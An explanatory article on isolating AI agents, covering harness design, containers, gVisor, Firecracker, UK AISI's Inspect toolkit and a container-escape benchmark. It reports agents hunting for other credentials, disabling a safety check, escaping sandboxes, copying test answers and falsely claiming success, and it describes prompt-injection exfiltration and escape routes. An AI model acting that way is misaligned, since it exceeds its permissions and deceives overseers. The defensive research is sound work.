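# Isolating AI agents that run code and use tools: sandboxes, restricted GPU access and the Model Context Protocol

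## What a sandbox for an AI agent has to confine

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act in repeated steps. It can write a program, run it, read the error, install a missing package and try again before any person looks at the result. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes agentic systems, which plan and then act on digital or physical surroundings through tools, from most deployed language models, which respond to an input and stop. Since an agent's programs run on real computers, often with private files and paid services within reach, its operator has to decide what they may access. Operators usually enforce these limits with a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code running in it can read, change, connect to and consume.

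Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a language model from Google's Gemma family gives odd answers to certain questions. The agent needs Python, a package for loading the model, a GPU (the processor such models need to run at a usable speed) and an access token for Hugging Face, the website that hosts the model's files. The token is a credential, a secret string that a service uses to check that a request comes from someone with access rights. Seer, a software framework in which agents study the inner workings of other models, includes a very similar experiment, in which an agent looks for a hidden bias in a modified Gemma model and is given a rented GPU, a list of Python packages and a Hugging Face secret.

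### From the model's output to its effects

The model only produces text. A program called the harness sends it the researcher's question and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here the function is "run Python" and the argument is a script that downloads Gemma and asks it one of the odd questions. The harness checks whether the call is allowed and, if it is, passes the script to a machine that executes it. The script has no effect until it runs. It then starts a process that contacts Hugging Face with the token, writes several gigabytes to a disk and fills the GPU's memory. The harness adds the script's output to the text that the model receives next, and the cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no tool call.

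Engineers have converged on roughly this division. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* separates the harness, which handles the loop, model calls, approvals and records, from "compute", where commands run and files change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service with a third part, the session. This is a log of everything that has happened, kept outside both the harness and the sandbox so that a new harness can resume the work after a crash. The harness matters for reliability as well as security. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the largest gains in agents' reliability come from changes around the model rather than to the model itself.

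In the Gemma task, the model that drives the agent runs on its maker's servers, so a sandbox around the researcher's scripts does not confine it. A sandbox can confine the generated code and sometimes the harness.

### Three arrangements

The simplest design puts the whole agent, both the harness and the generated code, in one sandbox, and the user talks to it over the network. Chase (2026), in *The two patterns by which agents connect sandboxes*, written for the agent-software company LangChain, lists the advantages: the agent behaves as it would on a developer's laptop, and it has direct access to its files. The drawback is that the harness needs a key to call the model, so the key has to be in the same sandbox as the code the model writes. Anthropic first built its hosted service this way. An attacker who could plant instructions in text the agent read only had to get Claude, Anthropic's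 model, to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new sessions without restrictions. Nuno Campos of Witan Labs, whom Chase quotes, adds that no part of such an agent can have more privileges than its command line, so if the agent may search the web, every script it generates has unlimited web access.

Running the agent loop inside the sandbox does have an advantage. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran the entire loop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and kept the user's credentials outside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that no process outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant exceptions, so neither a persuasive prompt nor a tired user could switch off the confinement. Anthropic moved the loop out because the product stopped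 working altogether whenever the virtual machine failed to start. It judged the loss of security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still confined the code.

In the second arrangement, the harness runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. The harness calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. If the sandbox fails, the harness records a failed tool call and can start another sandbox. Anthropic also found this arrangement faster, because a session no longer waits for a container (a group of processes with a restricted view of the system) that it may never need. The median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%. Chase points out a drawback, which is that each command crosses a network, and the delay adds up in tasks with many small steps.

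The sandbox covers less of the agent than its name suggests. Inspect, a toolkit for testing models from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs each tool's own code in the main evaluation process. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* notes that only the work a tool explicitly sends to the container runs there. An operator can therefore cut the container off from every network and still have a working web-search tool.

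The third arrangement keeps the agent outside the sandbox and gives it no command line on the sandboxed machine. In Seer's *Scoped Sandbox*, for example, the researcher writes a file of Python functions and marks those the agent may call. The GPU machine loads Gemma and serves the marked functions, one of which might take a sentence and return the list of numbers Gemma uses to represent it. The agent calls these functions by remote procedure call (RPC), which lets a program call a function in another process or on another machine much as if it were local. Seer can also offer the functions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for offering tools and data to AI applications. An MCP server is the program that offers these and carries out the calls.

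The third arrangement exposes the GPU machine much less than the second because only arguments and results cross the boundary, not code. This holds only if the functions are narrow, since a function that accepted arbitrary code would remove the protection. The agent also cannot try experiments that the researcher did not foresee, so Seer recommends served functions for controlled experiments and a full notebook for exploration. In Seer's version, the agent runs on the researcher's own computer, so the restriction protects the GPU machine but not the researcher's files, which need another safeguard.

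### Where the harm comes from

Operators face three sources of harm, and the oldest is the ordinary mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from an internal log. When a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), it issued a command to delete them on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been another user's. In the Gemma task, the equivalent would be a script that frees disk space by deleting a colleague's model files.

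In a prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the attacker types the text into the prompt, from indirect injection, where the attacker plants it in a web page, file or database that the agent will later process. In the Gemma task, an attacker could plant it in a package's README file or a model's description page. Checking the software that fetches such a page does not prevent the attack, because the malicious text is in the page's contents.

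The last source is a model that pursues its assigned task by forbidden means. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking anyone, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a deployment failed its safety check and the agent reran the command with the check switched off. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and has seen them search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. A model can do all this without having aims of its own, which Anthropic lists separately and says it does not currently see in practice. Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to prohibit, so better capability alone does not remove the problem.

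These sources can be hard to tell apart. An agent that uses a credential it happened to find may have misjudged its permissions or may have worked around an obstacle, and it is not always possible to tell which from its log. The distinction matters less when the sandbox boundary is well placed. If the Hugging Face token never enters the sandbox, generated code cannot send it anywhere, whether the code came from a mistake, an injected instruction or an attempt to get around an obstacle.

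### Why an instruction enforces nothing

The operating system and network equipment never process the sentence "You have no internet access" in a model's prompt. At best, it makes the model less likely to run a script that opens a connection. If the machine has a working route to the internet, such a script will still connect. The sentence can also do damage when it is false. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the machines access, and Claude at first took the real companies it reached for parts of the exercise.

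Training and filtering work better than a written instruction alone, but they only make attacks less likely to succeed. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but around 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt. These rates are good for a model but too high to rely on for protecting something valuable, since an attacker who can plant one malicious page can usually plant a hundred. Anthropic concludes that containment at the level of the environment should come first and steering the model's behaviour second.

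### What to limit, and what each limit costs

akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, a security engineer's survey of the field, describes the wish behind most sandboxes as letting an agent do an indeterminate number of things without breaking anything, acting illegally or running up costs. The two halves of that wish pull against each other at every resource.

A sandbox first has to confine the agent's access to files, because the agent's work consists of them. Too much read access exposes private keys and documents. UK AISI warns that an agent with write access to even one folder on the host (the computer on which the sandbox runs) could alter a configuration file there and give later test runs more privileges. Inspect therefore blocks writable host folders by default, so researchers who want the agent's plots and notes have to copy them out in a separate step.

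Egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, is how stolen data gets out and how an agent reaches other people's systems. File access and egress need to be considered together, because a secret leaks only if code can both read it and send it. Anthropic says that with controls on both, a hijacked agent in the sandbox of Claude Code, its coding agent, can neither steal login keys nor contact an attacker's server. Blocking all egress would stop the Gemma task at its first step, because the agent couldn't download the package or the model. Operators can install everything beforehand, but then the agent has to do without any package they didn't predict. Or they can write an allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others.

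An allowlist grants more access than it seems to. Claude Cowork had to be able to reach Anthropic's API. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key, and Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because its destination was permitted. Anthropic now treats permitting a domain as granting access to every function reachable there. The same caution applies to the researcher's list, because Hugging Face accepts uploads as well as downloads.

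Limits on processes govern which programs the code may start, under which user account and for how long. They cannot be very tight, because installing a package means running an installer. Strong separation of processes can also block security monitoring. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that the virtual machine isolating the agent also prevented their security software from monitoring activity inside it.

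Compute limits keep a program from using too much processing power, memory or money. One of UK AISI's sample configurations allows a container a single processor and half a gigabyte of memory, which is enough for editing text but too little to load even a small Gemma model. According to Seer, an A100, a data-centre GPU, costs about one to two dollars an hour, and Seer closes a sandbox after an hour by default. Its documentation says that an agent without a GPU is mostly restricted to black box investigations, in which it questions a model through a paid service and reads the answers. A researcher who set out to explain a model's odd answers would then mostly get more answers.

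OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of prompts, instructions and task files, and to give each storage credential only the scope that its connection needs. Anthropic is wary of relying on narrow scope, because doing so means guessing what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. For the Gemma task, it is safer to download the model before the agent starts and keep the token out of the sandbox. The agent will then have to stop and ask if it needs a second restricted model for comparison. Anthropic's account of auto mode describes sandboxing in general as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the host breaks the isolation.

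### Four questions for comparing systems

Vendors divide up and name these parts differently, but four questions apply to any of their systems.

1. Where does the harness run? The answer determines which of the agent's tools the sandbox covers at all.
2. What can the generated code reach? Only the machine's actual configuration settles this. Anthropic concluded after its incidents that checking every path to the internet before the tests began would have helped to expose the fault.
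3. What crosses the boundary on purpose? Mounted folders, package downloads, function calls and MCP results all count, and each needs examining in both directions, because data can leave by the same opening through which planted instructions arrive.
4. Who holds the credentials? They may lie in the sandbox, in the harness or in a separate service. Anthropic's hosted agents use the last option for MCP tools: a proxy receives a token that stands for the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and makes the outside call itself, so that the harness never handles the secret either.

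## Containers, gVisor and Firecracker

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the machine's memory, disks and network, so what generated code can reach depends first on it. Ordinary programs can't use these resources directly and must send the kernel requests, known as system calls. When a script in the Gemma task opens the model's configuration file, Python makes a system call, and the processor switches from the script's code to the kernel's. The agent's code is then passing input to the most privileged software on the machine. Containers, gVisor and Firecracker differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

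### A container: the host's kernel opens the file

Docker and similar tools build containers from Linux kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own process numbers, user IDs and network interfaces, so a script that lists the running programs finds only those in its own container. Control groups (cgroups) cap the processor time, memory and other resources the group may use. A seccomp-bpf filter restricts which system calls the processes may make and with what arguments. The container also has its own root directory, so the same path can refer to different files inside the container and on the host.

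The request to open the configuration file goes straight to the host's kernel. The filter checks that the process may make this kind of call. The kernel then follows the path from the container's root directory, checks the script's permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number that the script uses for later reads. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes namespaces and cgroups as extra fields that Linux attaches to each process. A container's process looks like any other in the host's process list.

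An operator can expose less of the kernel by tightening the filter, but then some programs stop working. Amazon Web Services (AWS) presented its alternative to containers in a 2020 paper, *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues). *Firecracker* puts the number of different system calls a trivial Linux program needs at 15, and cites a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. An agent that installs whatever package it wants needs close to the larger number.

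To escape a container, code needs an exploitable flaw in the host's kernel or in the container runtime, the program that sets up containers and has high privileges on the host. The kernel maintains the namespaces, cgroups and filters, so an attacker who controls it can bypass them all and read every other container on the machine. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, gives the example of a patched runtime flaw in runc, Docker's default runtime. The flaw left open a reference to a host directory, which a crafted container could use to reach the host's files.

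An agent can also crash a shared kernel by accident. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such cases on the platform where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One agent ran a text search over every file from the root directory down, and reading a special kernel file triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another was supposed to attack a separate target machine but ran the attack commands in its own container, which crashed the kernel there. A kernel crash stops every container that shares the kernel, although it does not let the agent escape. DeepSeek runs its containers inside virtual machines, which should keep such a crash from affecting the physical host.

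### gVisor: a second kernel answers first

gVisor, which Google released in 2018, puts a user-space kernel between the script and the host. This is an ordinary program, without the host kernel's privileges, that answers the sandbox's system calls. According to the documentation of gVisor, each sandbox has its own copy of this program, the Sentry, and each container in the sandbox has its own Gofer, a helper that provides access to files. Docker can start such a sandbox through a replacement runtime called runsc, so operators can keep the container images they already have.

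*The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes how gVisor handles a file request. The Sentry intercepts the script's call. If the file is in a file system that the Sentry implements itself, such as a temporary one in memory, the Sentry can usually handle the call without the host. If the file is on the host, the Sentry requests it from the Gofer, which opens permitted files and passes them back over a message channel. The Sentry handles later reads by calling the host's kernel itself and passing the data to the script.

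In the 2019 version, the Sentry offered programs 211 of Linux's 319 system calls. The other 108 did not work, so a program that depended on one of them could fail. To provide the 211, the Sentry needed only 55 different calls to the host, and a filter blocked it from making any others. The 55 did not include the calls for opening a file or creating a network socket, because gVisor's engineers had identified both as common routes of attack. gVisor therefore opens files through the Gofer and has its own network software.

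To escape a gVisor sandbox, code must first exploit the Sentry, which gives it control of a process with few rights. It then needs another flaw, either in the Gofer or in the part of the host's kernel that it can still reach. The host's kernel keeps its full privileges and serves every sandbox on the machine, so *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new operating system for cloud functions, groups gVisor with containers as a shared-kernel design. Young and colleagues consider gVisor arguably more secure than runc because of the narrow filter. The two judgments are compatible because gVisor greatly reduces contact with the shared kernel but does not eliminate it.

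### Firecracker: the guest has a kernel of its own

AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs on demand, and released its code in 2018. Firecracker creates microVMs, small virtual machines with their own Linux kernel and very few simulated devices. They use hardware virtualization, a processor feature that gives each virtual machine its own memory map and lets a complete guest kernel run without control over the host. KVM, part of the host's Linux kernel, manages this feature.

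In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the script's file request. It follows the path, checks permissions and returns the descriptor, so the host's kernel receives no system call from the script. If the file's contents aren't yet in the guest's memory, the guest kernel requests blocks by number from its virtual disk. The Firecracker process on the host reads those blocks from a disk image and copies them into the guest's memory.

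AWS offered a virtual disk rather than a shared host folder because file system code is large and complex, and block requests keep the guest away from much of it. An incident at DeepSeek supports this choice. After the company restricted access to some files, a sandboxed agent tried an obscure call that swaps the contents of two files. The attempt corrupted the file system's records and forced it to shut down. In a microVM with its own writable disk, such damage would stay on that disk.

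The version that Agache and colleagues tested simulated a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, the general-purpose program that Firecracker replaced, had more than 1.4 million lines and over 40 devices. AWS had also removed the GPU driver from the code it started with, so the Gemma task would not run at a useful speed on this version. The device list has grown since 2020, and each addition gives guest code more to attack. DeepSeek uses a disk that the guest reads as if it were memory, and another device that returns unused memory to the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a sandbox for agents, uses Firecracker partly because it has a device that carries messages between guest and host.

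AWS added another barrier outside the virtual machine. Before the guest boots, a program called the jailer moves the Firecracker process into its own root directory and namespaces, removes its privileges and applies a filter, which in 2020 allowed 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. This barrier uses the same Linux features as a container, but it surrounds a small, known program instead of the agent's code.

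AWS assumed from the start that an attacker may control the guest kernel. To go further, the attacker has to exploit Firecracker's device code, which gives access only to the jailed Firecracker process, and then exploit a flaw in the host kernel. However, a flaw in KVM could let the attacker bypass the jail, because KVM runs inside the host kernel with full privileges.

Engineers state this order of strength with more confidence than the evidence from practice supports. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, and they report from experience that programs like Firecracker mostly use that code. This is a reason to expect fewer escapes, but it doesn't measure how many occur. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on a shared benchmark. Tests have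 shown that capable models can exploit known weaknesses in containers, but researchers still rely largely on arguments from design to judge how many more attempts the same models would need against gVisor or a microVM.

### What all three leave open

None of the three designs checks whether an agent is misusing a permitted connection. Agents on DeepSeek's platform looked for ready-made solutions through services they were allowed to use. They installed newer releases of a package that already contained the function they had to write, and they fetched code from GitHub through a service meant for Go modules. DeepSeek now gives each sandbox a network filter that checks the address, port and protocol of its traffic. Such a filter can allow Python's package index and block JavaScript's, but it does not check whether a particular package contains the answer.

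Credentials raise the same difficulty. If the Hugging Face token is stored in a file inside the sandbox, the script can read it under all three designs, because in each case a kernel correctly carries out a permitted read.

Sandboxes on the same computer share its processor and memory chips. In a side-channel attack, code infers another sandbox's secrets from indirect signs, such as how long a memory access takes. Agache and colleagues write that no single layer can stop all such attacks. They recommend switching off the processor feature that runs two threads on one core, not merging identical memory pages and not sharing files between microVMs. Firecracker does not protect against attacks that use power or temperature.

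DeepSeek, by contrast, lets microVMs on the same server share one copy of their common read-only software in the host's memory. In the company's test, this cut peak memory use by 40.2%. The risk of sharing is easier to accept when all the sandboxes belong to one company than when they belong to customers who do not trust each other.

Sandboxes on the same host can also slow each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program that kept requesting memory, then added a busy neighbour every ten minutes until there were seven. The program slowed down under runc and gVisor because the sandboxes were competing for the same locks in the host's kernel. It did not slow down under Firecracker, because its guest kernel had obtained the memory once and then managed it alone.

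### Start-up time

Published start-up times vary because researchers stop timing at different points. In two studies that are now out of date, Young and colleagues timed the creation and removal of containers on a 16-core server, while Agache and colleagues used a 48-core AWS server and stopped timing when the first program in the guest started.

Several sources give more recent figures. Segarra and colleagues, at Imperial College London, Microsoft and the University of Chicago, timed how long a service that was not yet running took to answer a web request, repeating the test 1,000 times for each design on a 20-core Intel server. *VLM-in-Sandbox* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, reports the average time to create, start and remove a Docker-style container over 1,260 runs, none of which failed. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compares all three designs, but its purpose is to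 present a competing product, Edera, so its ranking needs independent confirmation.

| Measurement | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and colleagues, 2019: create and remove | 1.01 s | 1.12 s | – |
| Agache and colleagues, 2020: boot the guest | – | – | under 0.125 s |
| *Goldilocks Isolation*, 2025: start a container | 0.57 s | 0.68 s | 2.42 s |
| Segarra and colleagues, 2026: first answer, median | – | 0.16 s | 1.06 s; 0.07 s from a snapshot |
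| *VLM-in-Sandbox*, 2026: create, start and remove | 0.82 s | – | – |

The newer tests include work that AWS left out in 2020, such as starting the application and setting up its network, so their slower results don't necessarily mean that Firecracker has become slower. The guest kernel also affects boot time. AWS found that the standard Ubuntu kernel took 900 milliseconds longer to boot than its own trimmed one, which is nearly as large as the whole difference between the 2020 and 2026 results.

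Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a machine that has already booted, avoids most of this wait. Segarra and colleagues point out that a snapshot shared between customers must not contain any customer's code. After a restore, the guest must also reseed its random number generator, since machines restored from the same snapshot could otherwise generate the same secret keys.

gVisor's median start time was 0.16 seconds, but the slowest 1% of starts took about 1.2 seconds or more. When the researchers replayed a record of real cloud traffic, in which every request needed a new sandbox, one server sustained 43 requests a second with Firecracker and fewer than 9 with gVisor. They attribute these limits to competition for the host's resources. Their own system reached 862 requests a second, though they have an interest in showing that it performs well.

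### Memory and slowdown

The same caution applies to the memory figures. Agache and colleagues measured about 3 MB of overhead for each Firecracker microVM, against 131 MB for QEMU. They counted the memory the Firecracker process used beyond what was assigned to the guest, so the 3 MB excludes the guest kernel's memory. Young and colleagues give 15 MB for gVisor, which was the designers' target, not a measurement. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports about 50 MB for an idle Docker container containing an agent's tools and 200 MB at its peak. Those figures cover everything in the container, and isolation accounts for little of the total.

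MicroVMs waste memory that the 3 MB figure doesn't include. The host and the guest may each keep a copy of the same file data, and the host does not automatically get back memory that a program in the guest releases. At DeepSeek, one server has stably run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs.

How much gVisor slows a program depends mostly on how often the program calls the kernel. In 2019, a simple system call took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Opening and closing a file through the Gofer took 518 microseconds instead of 2.4, about 216 times as long, while files in the Sentry's own memory were only 12 times slower to open. Large downloads took 2.8 times as long, and importing common Python packages from the host usually took two to four times as long. Slower imports matter for the Gemma script, which first imports several large packages.

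gVisor's *Performance Guide* divides these costs into structural ones, which follow from having an extra kernel, and costs of implementation, which better code can reduce. A post from gVisor (2021) on its use at the Chinese company Ant says that the structural part can shrink but not disappear, and that its importance depends on the rate of system calls. An undated blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, shows the expected pattern, with a slowdown of 1.4 times for computing checksums, 5.8 times for a web server and more than 10 times for a database test that does almost nothing except send and receive. A single blogger's tests are weak evidence for the exact ratios.

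*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare company, gives current figures for work closer to what an agent does. gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The model took between half a second and three seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. In the 2026 tests by Segarra and colleagues, a web request to a running service took 121 microseconds without a sandbox, 240 in Firecracker and 387 in gVisor.

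Firecracker's weak point in 2020 was disk and network speed. It handled about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000, and about 15 gigabits of network traffic a second, compared with 44 on the host. AWS expected to improve both. Firecracker's effect on computation speed was negligible.

### What 1,000 short runs cost

Suppose the researcher starts 1,000 short agent runs, one after another, each in a new sandbox. With the times from *Goldilocks Isolation*, start-up takes a total of 570 seconds for containers, 684 for gVisor and 2,422 (about 40 minutes) for Firecracker. With the medians from Segarra and colleagues, it takes 161 seconds for gVisor and 1,055 for Firecracker, or 69 for Firecracker if each microVM starts from a snapshot. The 161-second total is probably too low, because multiplying a median ignores the slow starts. Firecracker can therefore be the slowest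 or the fastest choice, depending more on snapshots than on its design.

If all 1,000 sandboxes are open at once and idle, containers at 50 MB each use 50 GB. Adding the overheads from the older papers gives 65 GB for gVisor, and 53 GB for Firecracker before counting the guest kernels. The real gap appears to be wider, judging by DeepSeek's servers, which average about 1.6 TB of memory each. At the densities the company has reached, a container's share is about 0.5 GB and a microVM's about 2 GB, so a thousand containers would take up 0.5 TB and a thousand microVMs 2 TB. Part of this difference arises because DeepSeek gives microVMs different work from containers, and part may be spare capacity.

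For most agents, start-up time should not decide the choice of sandbox. The median microVM at DeepSeek runs for 15.5 minutes, and even the slowest start in the table takes less than 0.3% of that time. Start-up time matters more if the harness creates a new sandbox for every tool call. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a lighter tool that uses neither containers nor virtual machines, gives the example of a Python call that runs for 50 milliseconds. A container with a start-up time of 0.57 seconds would take more than ten times as long to start as to run that call. An operator can avoid this by keeping one sandbox open for the whole task, as DeepSeek does, but files and background programs from earlier steps then remain in it.

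### What operators run today

DeepSeek uses different designs for different tasks. It runs most software engineering and general tool use in containers inside virtual machines, and uses Firecracker for security tasks and agents that operate a computer. Tasks that need Android or another complete operating system run in full virtual machines. One unit of this platform, with about 160 servers, creates around 3 million sandboxes on a typical day and has had about 380,000 open at once.

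E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, builds on Firecracker, according to another developer's description in *Tracekit Box*. The healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* runs its agents under gVisor. Both tools were used in general cloud services before they were used for agents. AWS has run Lambda on Firecracker since 2018, and Google was using gVisor for its own on-demand functions by 2019.

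## The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect toolkit and its test of container escape

UK AISI tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which means running agents before anyone knows what they will try. Its toolkit, Inspect, keeps the harness outside and sends commands into the sandbox from there. In its August 2025 announcement, *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute named accidental damage to infrastructure as its main concern, but it was also running more and more tests in which the agent is supposed to break out. It has helped its American counterpart, CAISI, and two independent testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, adopt the same sandboxes.

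### One command, from request to result

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can repair a faulty Python program. Inspect copies the program into a new container and sends the model the task and a list of tools, including a shell (a command line). The model replies with a tool call for the shell, for example to run the program's tests.

The shell tool's code, which runs outside the sandbox, passes the command to a function named exec(), along with a working folder, a user account and a time limit if the evaluator wants them. The provider, the part of Inspect that manages one type of sandbox, then runs the command. Docker's provider starts it as a new process in the running container, so it runs with the container's files, memory limit and network settings.

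When the process ends, exec() returns the output, any error messages and a flag for success or failure. The tool turns these into text for the model.

UK AISI distinguishes two kinds of error. If a command runs too long or tries to open a forbidden file, Inspect can report this to the model, which may then try something else. If Inspect loses its connection to a remote container, it ends the attempt without reporting the error to the model. Some providers also repeat a command up to twice when the container service seems unreliable. Evaluators have to switch this off for commands that should run only once, such as one that adds a line to a file.

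### What stays outside, and what comes back

The key for calling the model stays in Inspect's process, so generated code can't read it unless a tool passes it into the container. The scoring code and the log of the agent's actions also stay outside, so an agent with full control of the container can delete the program it was meant to repair but can't change the log. UK AISI considers this design a security advantage because Inspect explicitly initiates everything that happens in the sandbox.

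The output returned from the sandbox is still untrusted because it comes from a machine that the agent controls. A file that the agent prints may contain a prompt injection, and the sandbox does not stop the model from receiving it. The output also passes through Inspect's Python code. UK AISI expects that sandboxed agents may in future try to reach that code with injection attacks, and it is considering defences. A successful attack would bypass the container and reach the process that holds the keys.

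Scoring can go wrong in simpler ways. Inspect's scoring code may send commands to the container, and if it runs tests that the agent could edit, the agent can pass by changing them. The evaluator can prevent this by copying the scoring tests into the container only after the agent has finished. Scoring code may also treat a partial result as complete, because exec() by default keeps only the last 10 megabytes of output and drops the rest without raising an error. UK AISI recommends writing long results to a file, because Inspect does raise an error when a file is too large to read.

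Evaluators need to take the same care with user accounts. If the container's default account has administrator rights, a tool that reads a file for the agent uses those rights unless the evaluator specifies the agent's own account. With those rights, the tool might give the agent a file that the agent could not have opened itself.

### Separate ratings for tools, host and network

UK AISI published a protocol with the toolkit to help evaluators choose a sandbox. It rates isolation separately for tools, host and network. Tool isolation covers which tools the model gets and whether it can run code. Host isolation covers how well the sandbox stops the agent from escaping it or damaging the host computer. Network isolation covers which other systems the agent can contact, including the internet. A single combined rating would hide important differences. For example, an agent in a strong virtual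 machine with open internet access has good host isolation but hardly any network isolation.

The choice of provider mostly settles host isolation. The 2025 toolkit had three:

- Docker Compose sets up one or more containers on a computer and is the easiest to start with.
- Kubernetes, a system for managing large numbers of containers, starts and stops them as demand changes and can simulate more complex surroundings.
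- Proxmox runs virtual machines, which UK AISI recommends for high-risk tests.

The current documentation adds Vagrant (another tool for virtual machines), the cloud services Daytona and Modal, and Nvidia's OpenShell. Its "local" option runs commands on the evaluator's own computer with no sandbox.

When the evaluator supplies no Docker Compose configuration, Inspect generates one that cuts the container off from every network. A configuration that the evaluator writes replaces the generated one, and Docker Compose normally allows outgoing internet connections. An evaluator who writes a file just to raise the memory limit therefore also gives the agent internet access, unless the file repeats the line that switches the network off. UK AISI warns about this in its documentation, but the mistake would not show up in the model's prompt.

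Inspect automatically checks that Docker is recent enough to support the features Inspect needs, but not whether Docker's security updates have been installed. The checks also block writable host folders, but a container with excessive privileges or access to the host's devices can still reach the host. The evaluator has to rule out both separately.

### Choosing for a coding test and for a cyber test

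The Python repair test needs a shell and a text editor but no internet access or special privileges. An ordinary Docker container without a network is a reasonable choice, since the most likely harm is a program that uses too much memory, which a memory limit prevents. The evaluator installs the necessary packages in the container image beforehand. The evaluator can specify the image by its digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, because a publisher may reuse a version name for a different image. Inspect gives every attempt its own sandbox, so one attempt can't interfere with another.

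If the test is to break into a second machine, the agent needs attack tools and a network connection to its target, and it will look for weaknesses in whatever it can reach. The evaluator can't restrict the tools much, so the host and network isolation have to be stronger. Inspect can create separate environments for the agent and the target. With Docker, an internal network can connect them without a route to the outside.

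A container is a poor outer boundary for this test because the agent may attack its own environment instead of the target, as an agent at DeepSeek did by mistake. Removing administrator rights inside the container does not solve this, since UK AISI warns that a capable model may regain them. Virtual machines managed through Proxmox would give the agent a kernel separate from the host's. Before the test starts, the evaluator should also try to reach the internet from the agent's machine. The evaluator should read the code of any custom tools too, because the container's network settings do not restrict them.

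Under UK AISI's guidance, the senior person responsible for a test and the technical lead make the decision case by case. Their choice depends partly on how well the model can escape, and until 2026 no benchmark measured this systematically.

### A sandbox within a sandbox

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) presented SandboxEscapeBench, a container escape benchmark that runs in Inspect. Most of the researchers work at UK AISI. The agent's commands run in a container inside a virtual machine, so that a successful escape does no harm. The researchers put a secret phrase, called a flag, in a file on the virtual machine but outside the container. An agent that reads the file has left the container but is still isolated from the computer that runs Inspect.

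The agent succeeds only by submitting the exact phrase. This rule was necessary because some models falsely claimed to have succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failed attempts and submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per attempt.

The benchmark has 18 public scenarios, and the researchers put a known weakness in each. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers. Eight concern the runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional, and two other experts independently gave similar ratings.

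| Difficulty | Estimated time for a professional | Orchestration | Runtime | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 10 minutes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 10–30 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 30 minutes–2 hours | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 minutes–1 hour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1–2 hours | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The scenarios range from exploiting obvious configuration mistakes to mounting sophisticated attacks on the runtime or kernel. Some level 3 scenarios have longer time estimates than those at level 4, so the levels rank difficulty only roughly.

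The prompt describes the exercise as authorised security work. It tells the agent that it is in a container and must escape, but not which weakness is present. The agent has a shell, internet access and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container, but no search tool. No security team is watching for an attack. In the first round, each model made five attempts at each scenario, or 90 in all, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

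### What the first models could do

OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% of its attempts and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download, in 16%. The uncertainty for the two leaders is about ten percentage points either way, so the test does not show which is better.

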